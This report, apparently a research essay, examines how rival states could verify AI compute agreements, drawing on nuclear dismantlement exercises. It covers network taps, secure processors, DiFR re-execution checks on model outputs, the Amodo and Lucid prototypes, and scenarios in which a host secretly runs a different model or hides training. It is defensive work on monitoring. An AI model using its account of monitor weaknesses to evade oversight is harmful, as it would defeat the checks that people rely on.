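A device is easier to trust if it is simple or if someone else can repeat its work and compare the answers. Warhead detectors with a pass/fail light are simple. TRIS used a custom circuit for a single logical operation on a compressed radiation spectrum. CIVET ran jointly developed software on basic hardware that inspectors could examine, according to Cankaya. But the measurements are secret, so an inspector cannot repeat a detector's calculation to check whether a flaw in the circuit is producing false passes.

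A network tap that only hashes is more complicated, because a single 100-gigabit link, a typical size at the edge of a data centre, can carry millions of data packets per second. However, other computers can check its hashes. In Cankaya's scheme, the host recomputes every hash, which would reveal an incorrect one regardless of what fault in the tap caused it.

In practice, the tap must also block hidden messages, which some fields in each packet could carry. Cankaya and colleagues therefore add an "active warden", which overwrites those fields and resends the packets with new timing. The most advanced warden Cankaya knows of ran on a reprogrammed commercial network switch, and nobody has yet built one as a fixed circuit. At the largest sites, Cankaya and colleagues would probably leave some of this rewriting to software running near each group of chips. That conflicts with Cankaya's later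 preference for taps without software.

The costs look modest. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to need a small team of engineers for a few months, plus fairly cheap parts. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that taps on a data centre's external links would cost less than 0.01% of the price of the data centre, and that optical taps on the much busier internal links would cost about 0.2–1.5%. Cankaya thinks companies and governments would accept a total below 10%, and ideally below 1%. Similar equipment is already in commercial use. The German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse used 60 such devices to record trading traffic in Frankfurt, though it did not need to protect them from sabotage by a government.

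A secure processor beside each AI chip, as in the flexHEG device that Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse favour, could observe much more. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes one that could save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips it exchanges data with. The processor can be far slower than the AI chip it monitors, but it still has to run programs, protect secret keys and interpret the data it collects. There is little precedent for a fast processor that two rivals both trust. Scher and Thiergart estimate that adding secure processors and tamper-proof enclosures to existing chips would take one to three years, and that making new AI chips with better security and replacing the old ones would take two to five.

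A secure processor can be small. Researchers have built a prototype called TrustGuard, a circuit that repeats an untrusted processor's arithmetic and holds back any output it cannot confirm. Its design is 3,543 lines of hardware code, which Cankaya considers short enough for engineers to prove mathematically that the circuit meets its specification. But TrustGuard relies on a single trusted circuit, so two rivals would still have to agree on who makes it.

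The AI chip could also report on itself through confidential computing, if both sides trusted its designer, its manufacturer and whoever manages its keys. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, current versions of confidential computing are generally impractical for the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

| Device | Main job | What both sides must trust | Can another machine check its answer? |
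|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation counter with a pass/fail light | Compare a measurement with a limit | The sensor, processor and program | No, because the measurements are secret |
| Hashing tap, in Cankaya's scheme | Commit the host to its network traffic | Splitters, one-way links and enclosures | Yes, the host recomputes every hash |
| Secure processor beside an AI chip | Watch or restrict the chip | The processor, its program and keys, and the enclosure | Only partly, because it alone sees some of the chip's activity |
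| AI chip reporting on itself | Run the model and state which program ran | The designer, factory, software and keys | The model's output, yes; the chip's report about itself, no |

### Why nobody can clear a finished chip

Engineers normally find faults by giving a chip inputs and checking its outputs. They can't try every input, even for a basic operation. There are 2^128 possible inputs for multiplying two 64-bit numbers, and a machine that tried a billion per second would need hundreds of billions of times the age of the universe to finish. A chip also has memory, so its answer may depend on what it did earlier. Testing a well-chosen sample works for accidental faults because they aren't designed to escape the tests, but someone who hides a function on purpose can make sure that ordinary tests miss it.

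As Harack and colleagues describe, imaging all the layers of the chip destroys it, and nobody can prove that the next chip is the same. Even with a complete image, engineers would still have to work out what tens of billions of transistors do. Comparing the image with the official design would help only if the design itself could be trusted, and modern designs include blocks bought from other companies. If a problem in the silicon is found later, the manufacturer cannot patch it like software.

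Warhead detectors share this difficulty with AI chips. Cankaya quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system". Still, a team can trace and argue about every connection in a processor with a few thousand transistors, but for a chip with tens of billions it has to rely on automated tools and on whoever made them.

### What random selection can catch

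The standard remedy is to take some of the units apart and use the rest. Suppose the host delivers N supposedly identical units, of which it has altered m. The inspector chooses k at random and dismantles them. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a, there are C(N, k) possible selections, and C(N−m, k) of them contain no altered unit. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

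1 − C(N−m, k) / C(N, k)

If the inspector dismantles five units out of ten, there are 252 possible selections.

| Altered units | Selections that miss all of them | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 126 | 50% |
| 2 | 56 | 78% |
| 3 | 21 | 92% |
| 4 | 6 | 98% |

Sampling favours the inspector when a cheat needs many altered units. If the host has altered 100 chips out of 10,000, dismantling 300 at random gives about a 95% chance of catching at least one. If only one chip is altered, the chance of finding it equals the share of chips dismantled, so dismantling 300 gives a 3% chance. For a 90% chance, the inspector would have to destroy 9,000 chips. Harack and colleagues raised this single-chip problem. Sampling works much better for modules as cheap as those in the British–Norwegian detector, because the host can supply plenty of spares.

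The formula also assumes that the laboratory recognises every alteration it examines. In the case with three altered units out of ten, if the laboratory has only an even chance of recognising each altered unit it examines, the chance of catching the host falls from 92% to 59%. If all three alterations are of the same kind, so that the laboratory recognises either all of those it examines or none, the chance falls to 46%. For an advanced AI chip, the chance of recognising a well-hidden change might be close to zero, and then taking more chips apart would achieve almost nothing.

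Comparing units with one another would not reveal a fault that they all share. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that altering thousands of chips one by one is implausible even for a powerful state. The more serious danger is a compromise in the design, packaging or factory, which would affect an entire production run. An inspector would be certain to select an affected unit but would have no unaffected one to compare it with.

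To find a shared fault, engineers have to examine the design before anyone makes the device. Publishing the design lets outsiders look for mistakes. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design meets its specification, can rule out whole classes of error. Adam Chlipala of MIT told the AViD workshop that making it cheaper could do much to eliminate vulnerabilities. Neither method shows that the factory followed the design. To check that, the two sides could buy devices from unrelated suppliers and compare their outputs, as Cankaya proposes. The two versions of the British–Norwegian software offered less protection because they used the same mathematics.

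### The prototypes so far

By late 2026 engineers were building the first systems that combined these parts. Amodo's pilot uses network taps, re-execution and a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. In August, Tom Milton described it in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* as still under construction in Sheffield. Milton runs Amodo, and he uses the article to ask the British government to support this kind of work. Amodo is working separately on packet hashing, power analysis and ways to wipe a computer's memory.

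The pilot compares results using the method in *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025). A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. It gives each possible token a score, and the software adds random numbers to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. If the inspector's computer has the seed that generated the random numbers, it can repeat the calculation and should nearly always get the same token. When the recorded token is different, the method measures how far its total fell below the expected token's. Rounding occasionally causes small mismatches, so the method averages over many tokens before it flags anything.

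More than 98% of tokens matched exactly in the tests. The method could also detect when a provider had compressed the model's weights to four bits each, which makes a model cheaper to run but changes its answers slightly. With 300 tokens, it scored above 0.999 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of honest from altered output. Checking takes fairly little computing, because a computer can often check finished text three to five times as fast as it could write it.

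Results were weaker when the honest provider might have been using either of two types of chip. Nvidia's A100 and H200 round differently, which widened the range of discrepancies that could arise without cheating. For one model with about 30 billion parameters, the method was then poor at detecting a small change in the setting that controls how random the output is. It worked well on the same model when both sides used H200s. Verifiers under an agreement covering many kinds of hardware would therefore need to either re-run the computation on matching chips or simulate the rounding exactly.

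False alarms could also be a problem at scale. In some of the paper's results, the method may flag up to 1% of honest batches, which could mean 100 false alarms in a day of 10,000 checks, though longer batches would help. Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on wrong settings, simulated bugs and compressed models, but a state that had studied the method would try something else.

The software is well ahead of the hardware that has to protect it. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* summarises Amodo's grades for the field's progress. The basic algorithms have advanced significantly, but securing the computers that do the re-execution, reporting the results, ensuring that taps are correctly installed and guarding the site are all "not on track". Nobody had begun testing re-execution systems by trying to break them.

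Lucid, a start-up, wants to fill part of that gap. It is fitting verification equipment to two servers, each with eight Nvidia H100 chips, at a government-funded research institute that runs real workloads. The equipment is meant to check where the chips are, what they are used for and which model they have loaded. A small module starts before the rest of the server, checks its built-in software and signs its power readings. A programmable network card enforces limits on traffic, and another computer compares all the evidence with the jobs the host has declared. Unlike Amodo's taps, this system never copies the full traffic.

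The institute also supplies the red team, the specialists who attack the system. They write the test plan without showing it to Lucid in advance, and the two organisations agree before testing how to publish the results, including failures. Britain and Norway never reported testing their detector in a similar way. Such testing is a good way to find weaknesses, but the institute's specialists are not a rival state, and a weapons laboratory might have attacks it would never use in a published test.

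Lucid gives itself 18 months to meet several targets. Its estimates of computing from power use should be within 10% of benchmark values, and the system should detect if someone moves the chips or sends more data than the rules allow. Lucid must also fix every serious vulnerability that the testers find. The 10% is a goal, not a measured error rate, and it would leave a lot of room for cheating at scale. If estimates for a data centre with 100,000 chips were all 10% too low, they could miss the equivalent of 10,000 chips' computing.

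Lucid says the result will not be "a treaty-grade verification stack". Sixteen chips are far fewer than a frontier data centre contains, and Lucid thinks the hardest parts of expanding the system are handling the number of devices and proving that each is properly installed. The design also relies partly on confidential computing, which requires trusting Nvidia.

Other approaches are at a similar stage. According to *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* (2026), more than 100 researchers and engineers met behind closed doors in San Francisco on May 17, 2026, to discuss how outsiders could check claims about AI systems. The organisers later published the talks, and their summary says that many methods were not ready for large-scale use. The most practical application seemed to be proving which version of a model is running. This is possible with current techniques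 and useful to companies worried about insiders tampering with their models. Anthropic has promised to build a prototype.

Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented a prototype that deals with the rounding problem in re-execution. Bing-Jyue Chen of the University of Illinois spoke about the work needed to produce a zero-knowledge proof, which has been more than 1,000 times the work of running the model. Chen's group reported a tenfold improvement on the best previous method, demonstrated on GPT-2, a small model from 2019.

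Milton estimates that only about 15 engineers worldwide do this work full time and that the field has spent less than £15 million on technical research for international agreements. The slow progress on hardware may therefore be due as much to low funding as to the difficulty of the problem.

### Candidates for joint design

Optical splitters and one-way links are the easiest candidates, since both sides can inspect and replace them. Power meters and other analog sensors are also promising. Speakers at AViD pointed out that the sensors' coarse readings reveal less about a company's work, and that a hostile state would find it harder to manipulate measurements from outside a chip than the chip's own reports. A jointly designed meter with an agreed limit would closely resemble the British–Norwegian detector and have similar problems with thresholds. Kimpson and colleagues also found that power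 readings alone can miss a great deal of hidden computing.

Rivals should design the hashing tap together, but they don't need to jointly build every part. They have to agree on its specification anyway, and they could also jointly develop the hashing circuit, since it is small and does one fixed job. The receiver that turns light into bits is much harder to inspect, so each side would do better to supply its own and compare the results. This approach is closer to Cankaya's position than to full joint design, although the two sides would still share most of the engineering decisions.

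The secure processor is a weaker candidate. A very simple one, made in an older factory that both sides could watch, might eventually work. It could be possible to break into as long as every break-in left evidence, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares to the IAEA's approach. But a data centre with 100,000 AI chips might need 100,000 of these processors, and dismantling 1,000 would give only a 1% chance of finding a single altered one. A few taps at the edge of the building would be much easier to inspect and guard. The designers of flexHEG also accept that early versions may have to compromise on security.

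Rivals should not try to jointly design an advanced AI chip for verification. Even if their companies agreed to share the necessary secrets, neither government could confirm that the finished chips matched the design. Rivals can still use existing advanced chips for re-execution, as long as each side chooses its own and no verdict depends on only one side's machines.

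## Can partners work in sensitive places without giving away secrets?

A device that both sides can check still has to be installed and used in a building full of things the host wants to hide. Britain and Norway rehearsed this in three exercises between 2008 and 2010, set in the invented states of Torland and Luvania. They protected their real secrets mainly by keeping them out of the exercises. That made the joint research safe, but also made it weaker evidence of what would happen around a real warhead.

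### Negotiating the visit, 2008

In the first two exercises, Norway played Torland, which had nuclear weapons, and Britain played Luvania, which did not. This reversed their real roles, so the Norwegian hosts had no warhead secrets to reveal. The British were guests at a Norwegian nuclear site standing in for a weapons laboratory. Torland had promised to dismantle its last ten "Odin" gravity bombs and invited Luvania to monitor the process for one of them. That bomb was represented by the cobalt-60 mock-up on which the partners later tested their detector.

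The British team made a familiarisation visit in December 2008 to learn how the bomb would move through the site, find the points where someone could divert material, and negotiate which seals and measurements the inspectors could use later. The planners had tested the scenario in a dry run a month earlier and found a lot of unfinished work. The UK-Norway Initiative (2009) calls the dry run indispensable in its slides.

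Both teams bargained hard. The British kept reminding their hosts that the effort depended on Torland's cooperation, while the Norwegians agreed to many requests only "in principle", which let them back out later. Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo of VERTIC, which observed the project, describe one dispute in *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* (2010). The British asked to use the information barrier on the bomb before it went into a container, to be sure they were measuring the bomb and not something else in the box. The Norwegians suspected a ploy and refused. The British then admitted that they had partly wanted more time to look at the bomb's shape and casing.

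The Norwegians also disagreed among themselves. Their policy was to grant access unless they found a security or proliferation reason to refuse, but their head of security wanted the inspectors to justify each request.

By the end of the visit the teams had a written monitoring agreement, but several parts lacked detail. The planners had no time for another round of talks before the next exercise, so they filled the gaps by writing the minutes of an imaginary workshop. Many of the British players never read the minutes, and some of the Norwegians found it hard to absorb a document they had not helped to write.

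### Watching the dismantlement, 2009

In June 2009 the British returned to follow the bomb until its "pit", the part that would contain the plutonium, was in a monitored store. Torland's staff took the bomb apart out of the inspectors' sight, so the inspectors had to control the space around the work. They first swept the area with gamma and neutron detectors to check that it contained no radioactive material. Then they sealed possible ways out and monitored the people, equipment and containers going in or out. Afterwards they swept the area again to check that nothing had been left behind.

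The hosts supplied all the equipment used in the high-security area so that the inspectors could not bring in a hidden recorder. But this meant the hosts could replace a broken seal with an identical one. The inspectors therefore applied a mixture of glitter and adhesive to each seal, let it set in a random pattern, and photographed it. Later they took a second photograph and, in an office outside the high-security area, compared the two by switching quickly between them on their own computers.

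The hosts searched the inspectors with metal detectors, took away their phones and watches, and gave them numbered notepads that security staff checked afterwards. The inspectors could not even bring in tissues, although several had bad colds.

Afterwards, the inspectors reported with high confidence that the declared object had gone through the whole dismantlement process, and the hosts were satisfied that they had protected their secrets. The UK-Norway Initiative acknowledged that both teams felt this way despite obvious weaknesses in the technology, the procedures and the hosts' security.

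The most serious security failure was a shortage of escorts. The teams had agreed that the hosts would take every measurement under the inspectors' supervision, but because of a misunderstanding the inspectors took the measurements themselves. They sometimes outnumbered the host staff and could work unsupervised. At a real weapons site, an unescorted inspector with a radiation detector might have learned the secrets the rules were meant to protect.

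The inspectors had problems too. Some seals peeled off the painted walls, and vehicles were almost impossible to seal properly. The hosts had covered some of the dismantlement tools, which the inspectors could not seal because the staff needed them. A cover could have hidden a shielded container for smuggling out material. At one point an employee who knew nothing about the exercise pulled on a sealed door, and the inspectors used imaginary camera footage to establish what had happened.

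None of the checks could confirm that the object was an Odin bomb in the first place. Several inspectors thought monitoring had started too late. If they had watched Torland remove the bomb from the aircraft or missile that carried it, or at least from a military store, they would have had better reason to believe it was genuine.

The inspectors' confidence seems to have come partly from the hosts' behaviour. In their report, the inspectors called Torland's cooperation "exemplary" and listed it among the grounds for their conclusion, and the two teams became friendlier during the week. But the planners had not asked anyone to cheat, so the exercise could not show whether a dishonest host would have made the inspectors less confident.

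### A less helpful host, 2010

In December 2010 the two countries swapped roles and moved to a British Atomic Weapons Establishment site. The British, now playing Torland, used a low-security building and added checkpoints and searches like those at a real weapons complex. Some of the Norwegian inspectors had worked on chemical weapons inspections or national nuclear safeguards, and others had been hosts in the earlier exercises.

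The planners wanted to know how security and safety rules would affect an inspection. They told the British to put security first, act as if they had little experience of inspections, and respond to requests but not volunteer help. The Norwegians had one day to negotiate and one day to visit a building where inspectors would first see the bomb in its container. The Norwegians had to understand the building's role in the dismantlement, look at the container, try out seals, and plan where to use the radiation detector.

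On the first day, the Norwegians asked for drawings of the building, details of how the bomb would be transported, and the container's dimensions and construction. They also wanted to measure background radiation, record the site's GPS position, and see all ten bombs to confirm the number. The UK-Norway Initiative reports that the hosts refused or postponed most of these requests and had a reason each time: a floor plan would help an intruder, the container was part of the bomb's protection, and background radiation might reveal other work at the site.

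Unclear language made things worse. The Norwegians misunderstood what the building was for. The British had set it aside for inspections and would not say where Torland normally stored its bombs. The teams also disagreed about the 75-minute limit on each visit. The Norwegians thought it covered only the room with the container, but the British counted the whole building, including the area where changing into protective clothing used up much of the time. Explosives and radiation rules also allowed only four inspectors in at once, so the team had to split up and had trouble coordinating. The hosts admitted that they also wanted these limits because small, short visits were easier to guard.

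As a result, the Norwegians could not do the most important part of their job. To find ways of diverting material, they needed to know about the doors and neighbouring rooms, but they had no drawings and had to stay on marked walkways. They could check that a seal was intact, but they did not know how the container was built, so they could not tell whether the seal would protect it. A seal on the lid is little use if someone can unscrew the base. The same missing information kept them from planning how to use the detector.

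A trial of random selection was more successful. The hosts offered a batch of seals, and the Norwegians chose two sets at random. They took one set away for destructive examination in a laboratory, so the hosts could not tamper with the seals without risking discovery, as with the detector's spare modules. A host carried the other set in a clear plastic bag while the inspectors watched it. But both sides lost sight of this set at some points before the hosts attached the seals to the container. In a real inspection, someone could have swapped the seals in that time.

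The Norwegians formally completed their tasks but had little confidence in what they had learned. The two governments concluded that a cooperative host makes inspections easier and increases confidence. This is plausible, but comparing the 2010 exercise with those in Norway does not prove it. The exercises in Norway had different teams, a different site and more time, and the planners in 2010 had deliberately made the security intrusive. The 2010 exercise is better evidence about particular failures that could happen with any host, such as leaving the word "facility" undefined.

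Norway and the United Kingdom later recommended that inspectors visit a site several times and that both sides agree on definitions, rights and procedures before an inspection. A host may change its behaviour, and only clear, agreed procedures can limit the damage if it does. The host can prepare a general plan before a treaty exists, but must work out the details with its partner. It may also need permission from its own safety regulators, which can take a long time.

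The two governments also suggested that hosts ask why each piece of information is classified. For example, a host might share some details of a building's physical protection and then change the security to compensate. In 2010 the hosts treated nearly every kind of information about the building as too sensitive to share.

### Trust and confidence

After the three exercises, the partners asked what inspectors meant by "high confidence". Researchers at King's College London worked with them on a further series of exercises for students, which began in 2013. Six had taken place by 2015, with participants from Britain, the United States, Russia, Germany, South Africa and Egypt, as Allen, Bowen and colleagues (2016) report in *Exploring the Role of Trust in Verifying Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement*.

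The King's researchers based their study on the distinction between confidence, which rests on evidence, and trust in the other side's intentions. Comparing two photographs of a glitter seal gives an inspector grounds for confidence that nobody replaced it, while believing that Torland sincerely wants to disarm is a form of trust. Two friendly states may trust each other but have little ability to detect cheating. Norway and the United Kingdom warned that familiarity could lead inspectors to mistake their trust in the hosts for confidence in the process. The 2009 inspectors may have done this when they cited the hosts' cooperation in support of their findings.

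In the students' scenario, inspectors visited an imaginary dismantlement site after a break in the chain of custody, the continuous record of where the warhead and its parts had been. They had to discuss the cause of the break with the hosts and decide whether to accept an explanation of something they had not seen. The researchers controlled the technical information and the human factors, and collected the students' views through questionnaires, interviews, focus groups and comments during the exercise.

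Bowen, Elbahtimy and colleagues published the results in *Trust in Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (2018). They found that trust had a "subtle but powerful role", according to Brunts's 2020 review, *Brunts on Bowen and ElBahtimy and Hobbs and Moran*. Secrecy always leaves gaps in what inspectors can observe, and the students filled those gaps partly with their impressions of the other side. The book argues that treating verification as purely technical could be dangerous.

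The researchers cautioned that their conclusions were not exhaustive and that hostile relationships and possible deception needed more study. Brunts suspects that trust would matter much more between adversaries, but the exercises did not test this. Students have less at stake than officials whose country could be deceived. An American–British exercise with professionals in 2010 and 2011 lends the conclusions some support. It showed that confidence in a verification process could be easily disrupted, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*.

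These findings are a reason to be careful about friendly relations in a joint project. Engineers who get on well will solve practical problems faster, but a state that wanted to cheat would benefit from the same goodwill. One precaution would be to have people who have never met the hosts review the inspectors' evidence.

### What the exercises protected

The partners relied mainly on an invented scenario, unclassified substitutes, role reversal and agreed procedures. The joint planning team checked its work against the Non-Proliferation Treaty at the start and throughout. The two governments' reports show no sign that any weapons information leaked.

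But the exercises could not show how well the same procedures would protect a real warhead. Cliff and colleagues point out that the partners focused more on the proliferation risks of the exercises than on those of real dismantlement. In 2008 and 2009, the Norwegian hosts did not know what a nuclear-weapon state would most need to hide, so they protected what seemed most worth protecting. When the hosts lost control of the measurements, the inspectors could have learned only about a cobalt source.

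The UK-Norway Initiative also identified a risk that several unclassified answers could together reveal a secret, even when each request seems harmless. It suggested that hosts might agree to requests only in principle until they had seen them all. That makes sense for security, but inspectors may find it hard to plan around promises the host can still withdraw.

### Substitutes for secret models and chips

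An American–Chinese team could begin in a similar way, on computers that hold no secrets. Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes and small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure. They do not propose a detailed exercise, but one could be modelled on the British–Norwegian method.

The team could use an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, instead of a secret one. The host might declare that its chips were only answering questions with this model, then secretly run a different one or start training. The inspectors would look for the violation using network taps and re-execution. At the end, the host would reveal what it had done, and both sides could count the violations the inspectors missed and the false alarms they raised. This would add the deliberate cheating that the Norwegian exercises left out.

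An open-weight model is a poor test of whether the equipment leaks secrets, because its weights are already public. The organisers could give the host an invented secret to protect, such as a long random number stored with the model. The inspectors' side would then try to recover it through the verification equipment. If it succeeded, the engineers would have found a leak without losing anything valuable.

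Older chips would reduce the risk of revealing how the newest ones work, and a small cluster would be cheaper to build and guard. However, testing on an easy substitute can make equipment look better than it is, as cobalt-60 did for the British–Norwegian detector. A tap that works on eight older chips might fail on the much faster links of a large modern cluster. The team would have to move on to larger open-weight models and newer hardware before it could draw many conclusions about a frontier data centre.

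The site could be a computing hall in a third country, with no other users and no connection to a company's network. It would hold no real secrets, so it would need far less protection than the neutral data centre in the Oxford proposal. Once the equipment worked there, the team could try it in an unimportant part of a commercial data centre, with the owner's usual guards and safety rules in place. The 2010 exercise supports including this second stage, because many of its difficulties came from how a secure site operates.

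Having the teams swap roles as host and inspector would be especially useful, since each country would do both under a real agreement. American and Chinese engineers would each see which of their own requests look like spying when the other team makes them. Practising how to hide a training run would also teach both sides how to cheat. Each side might therefore hold back its best methods, so a successful exercise would not show that inspectors could detect them.

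Before anyone entered the building, the two sides would need to agree on what seemingly obvious terms mean, such as whether "training" includes small adjustments to a finished model and whether "the data centre" includes the storage machines and the administrators' separate network. They would also have to decide who accompanies a technician replacing a broken chip and whether the inspectors' time limit includes security checks. The host would need to consider its answers as a whole, because the number of chips, their power use and their repair records might together reveal more than it intended.

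### Export controls and security rules

A project that used substitutes would still be subject to export controls. Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty's ban on nuclear assistance, these controls let governments license work that would otherwise be illegal. A joint AI project would therefore need official approval on both sides, even if universities or companies did most of the work.

Researchers in the United States who work with people from a rival country may have to check them and their institutions against sanctions lists, consider possible military links and consult the Commerce Control List, the government's list of items subject to export controls. Bucknall and colleagues note that the list includes encryption software, so the project's engineers would need to check whether the controls applied to the cryptography in their tap. If companies set up a joint venture, the government might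 also review the investment on national security grounds.

Hardware is likely to be harder. Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the United States was controlling exports of high-end AI chips to more than a dozen countries. Older chips may not solve the problem, since in 2022 Washington restricted sales to China of Nvidia's A100, then two years old. A site in a third country might not help either, because American controls can still apply to chips that someone moves or resells abroad. The simplest choice would be hardware that both countries could already buy legally.

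Conversation can count as an export too. American rules have long treated showing controlled technology to a foreign national, even inside the United States, as an export to that person's country, but they have generally excluded published information. Open development therefore has a legal advantage as well as attracting scrutiny. A joint team could discuss a published tap design and an open-weight model much more freely than an unpublished circuit or the internal workings of a new chip. China has its own laws on state secrets and on exports of data and technology, so its engineers might need permission for the same meeting.

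Washington has revised its chip controls several times since 2022, so a project that was legal when planned might be illegal by the time the equipment shipped. The safest arrangement would be written permission from both governments, naming the people, the equipment, the site and the information they could share. Lawyers would need engineers' help to draft it, because the usual checks, as Bucknall and colleagues point out, take little account of how a particular technology works. A sanctions search would not reveal that a harmless-looking measurement exposed a chip's design. Engineers would need to review each exercise for such risks, much as the British and Norwegian planners did for theirs.

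## What did countries without nuclear weapons contribute?

Norway was the only non-nuclear-weapon state in the exercises with Britain. More than two dozen others have since worked on the same problem in the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification (IPNDV). They have supplied test sites, nuclear material, instruments and many of the people who played inspectors. Their work has produced detailed procedures and some useful measurements, but no approved device or treaty.

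### A partnership of thirty countries

The IPNDV grew out of a project that NTI finished in July 2014 with help from the American, British, Norwegian and Swedish governments. Corey Hinderstein, who led the project, recalled in *Remarks at the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (2024) that the British–Norwegian work was a main reason it paid so much attention to countries without nuclear weapons. The project's more than 40 experts recommended that governments work together to find gaps in verification methods. The US State Department announced the partnership in December 2014.

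The International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification has 30 member countries plus the European Union, according to *Partenariat international pour la vérification du désarmement nucléaire* (2024), a working paper by the United States and Switzerland for a treaty meeting. The United States, the United Kingdom and France are the only nuclear-weapon states among them. The other members include Brazil, Indonesia, Nigeria and Switzerland. Russia and China are not listed. Half of the 30 countries belong to NATO, and Australia, Japan, the Philippines and South Korea are also American allies. Like the British–Norwegian project, the partnership has therefore not shown that rivals can do verification research together.

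In the first phase of the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, which ended in December 2017, three working groups studied on-site inspections, technology and the aims of monitoring. They divided a warhead's dismantlement into 14 steps, from its removal from a missile or aircraft, through transport, storage and disassembly, to the disposal of its parts. The model helps inspectors see where they might lose track of a warhead, which a host could swap during a single unwatched journey. But much of the thinking came from the nuclear-weapon states. Plant traces the 14 steps largely to a British concept and says the United States supplied far more background research than Britain did. He also points out that the first phase considered only a single warhead and ignored the wider treaty.

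Countries without nuclear weapons became more prominent in the second phase, from March 2018 to December 2019. Marek Sobótka, a Polish colonel, co-chaired the group on weapon declarations. At a London meeting, the group ran a tabletop exercise based on the treaty that limited conventional forces in Europe. NTI's *IPNDV Experts Tackle 14 Steps of Disarmament Lifecycle* lists two questions that needed more work: which undeclared sites inspectors could demand to visit, and how to check warheads inside containers. An AI agreement would raise the first question too, because a government might hide a data centre.

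NTI's *IPNDV Phase II Summary Report* describes five practical events. Germany and France held a mock dismantlement, and a tabletop exercise took place in Utrecht. A Dutch research organisation demonstrated ways to detect explosives, and Belgium's nuclear research centre tested radiation detectors. Canadian Nuclear Laboratories showed how muons, particles that cosmic rays produce in the atmosphere, could reveal nuclear material in a container. The partnership concluded that verifying dismantlement with many countries was possible but difficult, and that the methods would have to suit each country's weapons complex.

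The third phase began in 2020, and the pandemic soon forced the partners to meet online. They next met in person in June 2022, when more than 50 people from 19 countries worked through the transport and storage of warheads in Brussels, according to NTI. The partners later had two groups work on an invented country called Ipindovia. In one scenario it had to cut its arsenal from 500 warheads to zero, and in the other it could keep up to 500. A cap on the computing used to train AI models would resemble the second scenario, because inspectors would have to check compliance with a limit while permitted activity continued.

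The partnership's third phase was due to end in 2025, and the partners planned to start a fourth in early 2026. Hinderstein said in June 2024 that the American weapons agency hoped to maintain or increase its involvement, but the Biden administration left office seven months later. In April 2026 *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, a paper from the Vienna research centre VCDNP, urged governments to support the partnership. The United States and Switzerland had wanted that year's conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty to support the partnership's work. The conference ended on May 22 without consensus, as the previous two had (Rauf 2026, *The Bomb Wins Again*).

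### Two mock dismantlements in Germany

Germany and France held their two NuDiVe exercises in a radiation laboratory in Jülich, Germany. At the 2019 exercise, experts from 13 countries trained for two days, then spent three days conducting an inspection with real instruments and substitute radioactive sources. NTI reported that the exercise showed that states with and without nuclear weapons could create a credible verification process together.

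Experts from 11 countries took part in the second exercise, in April 2022, which ended with the inspectors refusing to confirm the dismantlement. Universität Hamburg's *Documentation of the NuDiVe 2022 exercise* candidly describes what went wrong. The hosts, from Ipindovia, had to dismantle a warhead, and the inspectors had to make sure nobody diverted any of its nuclear material. A source containing californium-252 and barium-133 imitated about 50 grams of plutonium.

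The organisers added several instruments to make the second exercise more realistic. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency brought a gamma-ray camera that could scan a whole room for hidden radioactive material. In 2019, a host had to sweep the walls and floor by hand while an inspector gave directions. Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, supplied TRIS, a detector that stores a radiation template of an object and later checks whether another measurement matches it. A German company provided an electronic seal, already used by the IAEA, that sends light through a loop of optical fibre around a container and records when anyone opens the loop.

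The teams also hashed the inspection photos and video, much as the proposed taps would hash a data centre's traffic. A host did this on a computer that both sides had approved, while inspectors watched and passed the hashes to their office by voice. The office could check the files against the hashes when they arrived.

The procedures required the teams to seal the container of nuclear material immediately after the mock dismantlement, before it left the room. The hosts mistakenly thought the seal needed equipment in another room and proposed moving the container there. The inspectors on the spot agreed without asking their team leader. Nobody had checked the second room for radioactive material or for ways to smuggle material out, and for part of the time only one inspector watched the unsealed container. A camera failed while the teams were applying the seal. The terminal for the seal also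 malfunctioned, and the hosts' technicians brought in a replacement that nobody had declared authenticated.

The inspectors reported that they could not be confident all the material was still there. They had not checked the cart under the container for radiation, and the video did not rule out that a host leaning over the container had removed something. They also did not want to rely entirely on their colleagues' accounts, since an inspector might have been distracted or even bribed. The hosts accepted part of the blame for the mistake but were sure that nobody could have diverted anything. They asked the treaty's commission to review the incident.

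The four evaluators attributed much of the failure to poor preparation. The pandemic had prevented the teams from meeting in advance, and several participants were new to verification. The organisers had introduced a simple checklist, partly because the 2019 evaluators had asked for more flexibility. Participants relied on it instead of the full procedures, which gave a different limit on how many people could be in the room. The 2022 evaluators wanted stricter control.

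The Jülich exercise was a better test of verification than the 2009 exercise in Norway, in which the inspectors reported high confidence despite obvious weaknesses. The Jülich inspectors got on well with their hosts but still refused to approve the result. The organisers suggested that a controller with the power to intervene might have made the inspection "a full success". Intervention might have been useful for training, but it would have hidden how easily a team can lose track of the material.

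The exercise also shows how a host can fail an inspection through carelessness. The organisers noted that when a team makes a mistake while moving or sealing the material, it can rarely fix the mistake by repeating the step. Similarly, if a network tap stopped working for an hour, inspectors could replace it but could not record the traffic it had missed. An AI agreement would need rules for such gaps, because treating every gap as cheating would punish honest hosts, while ignoring them would give dishonest hosts a way to cheat.

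### Tests with real plutonium

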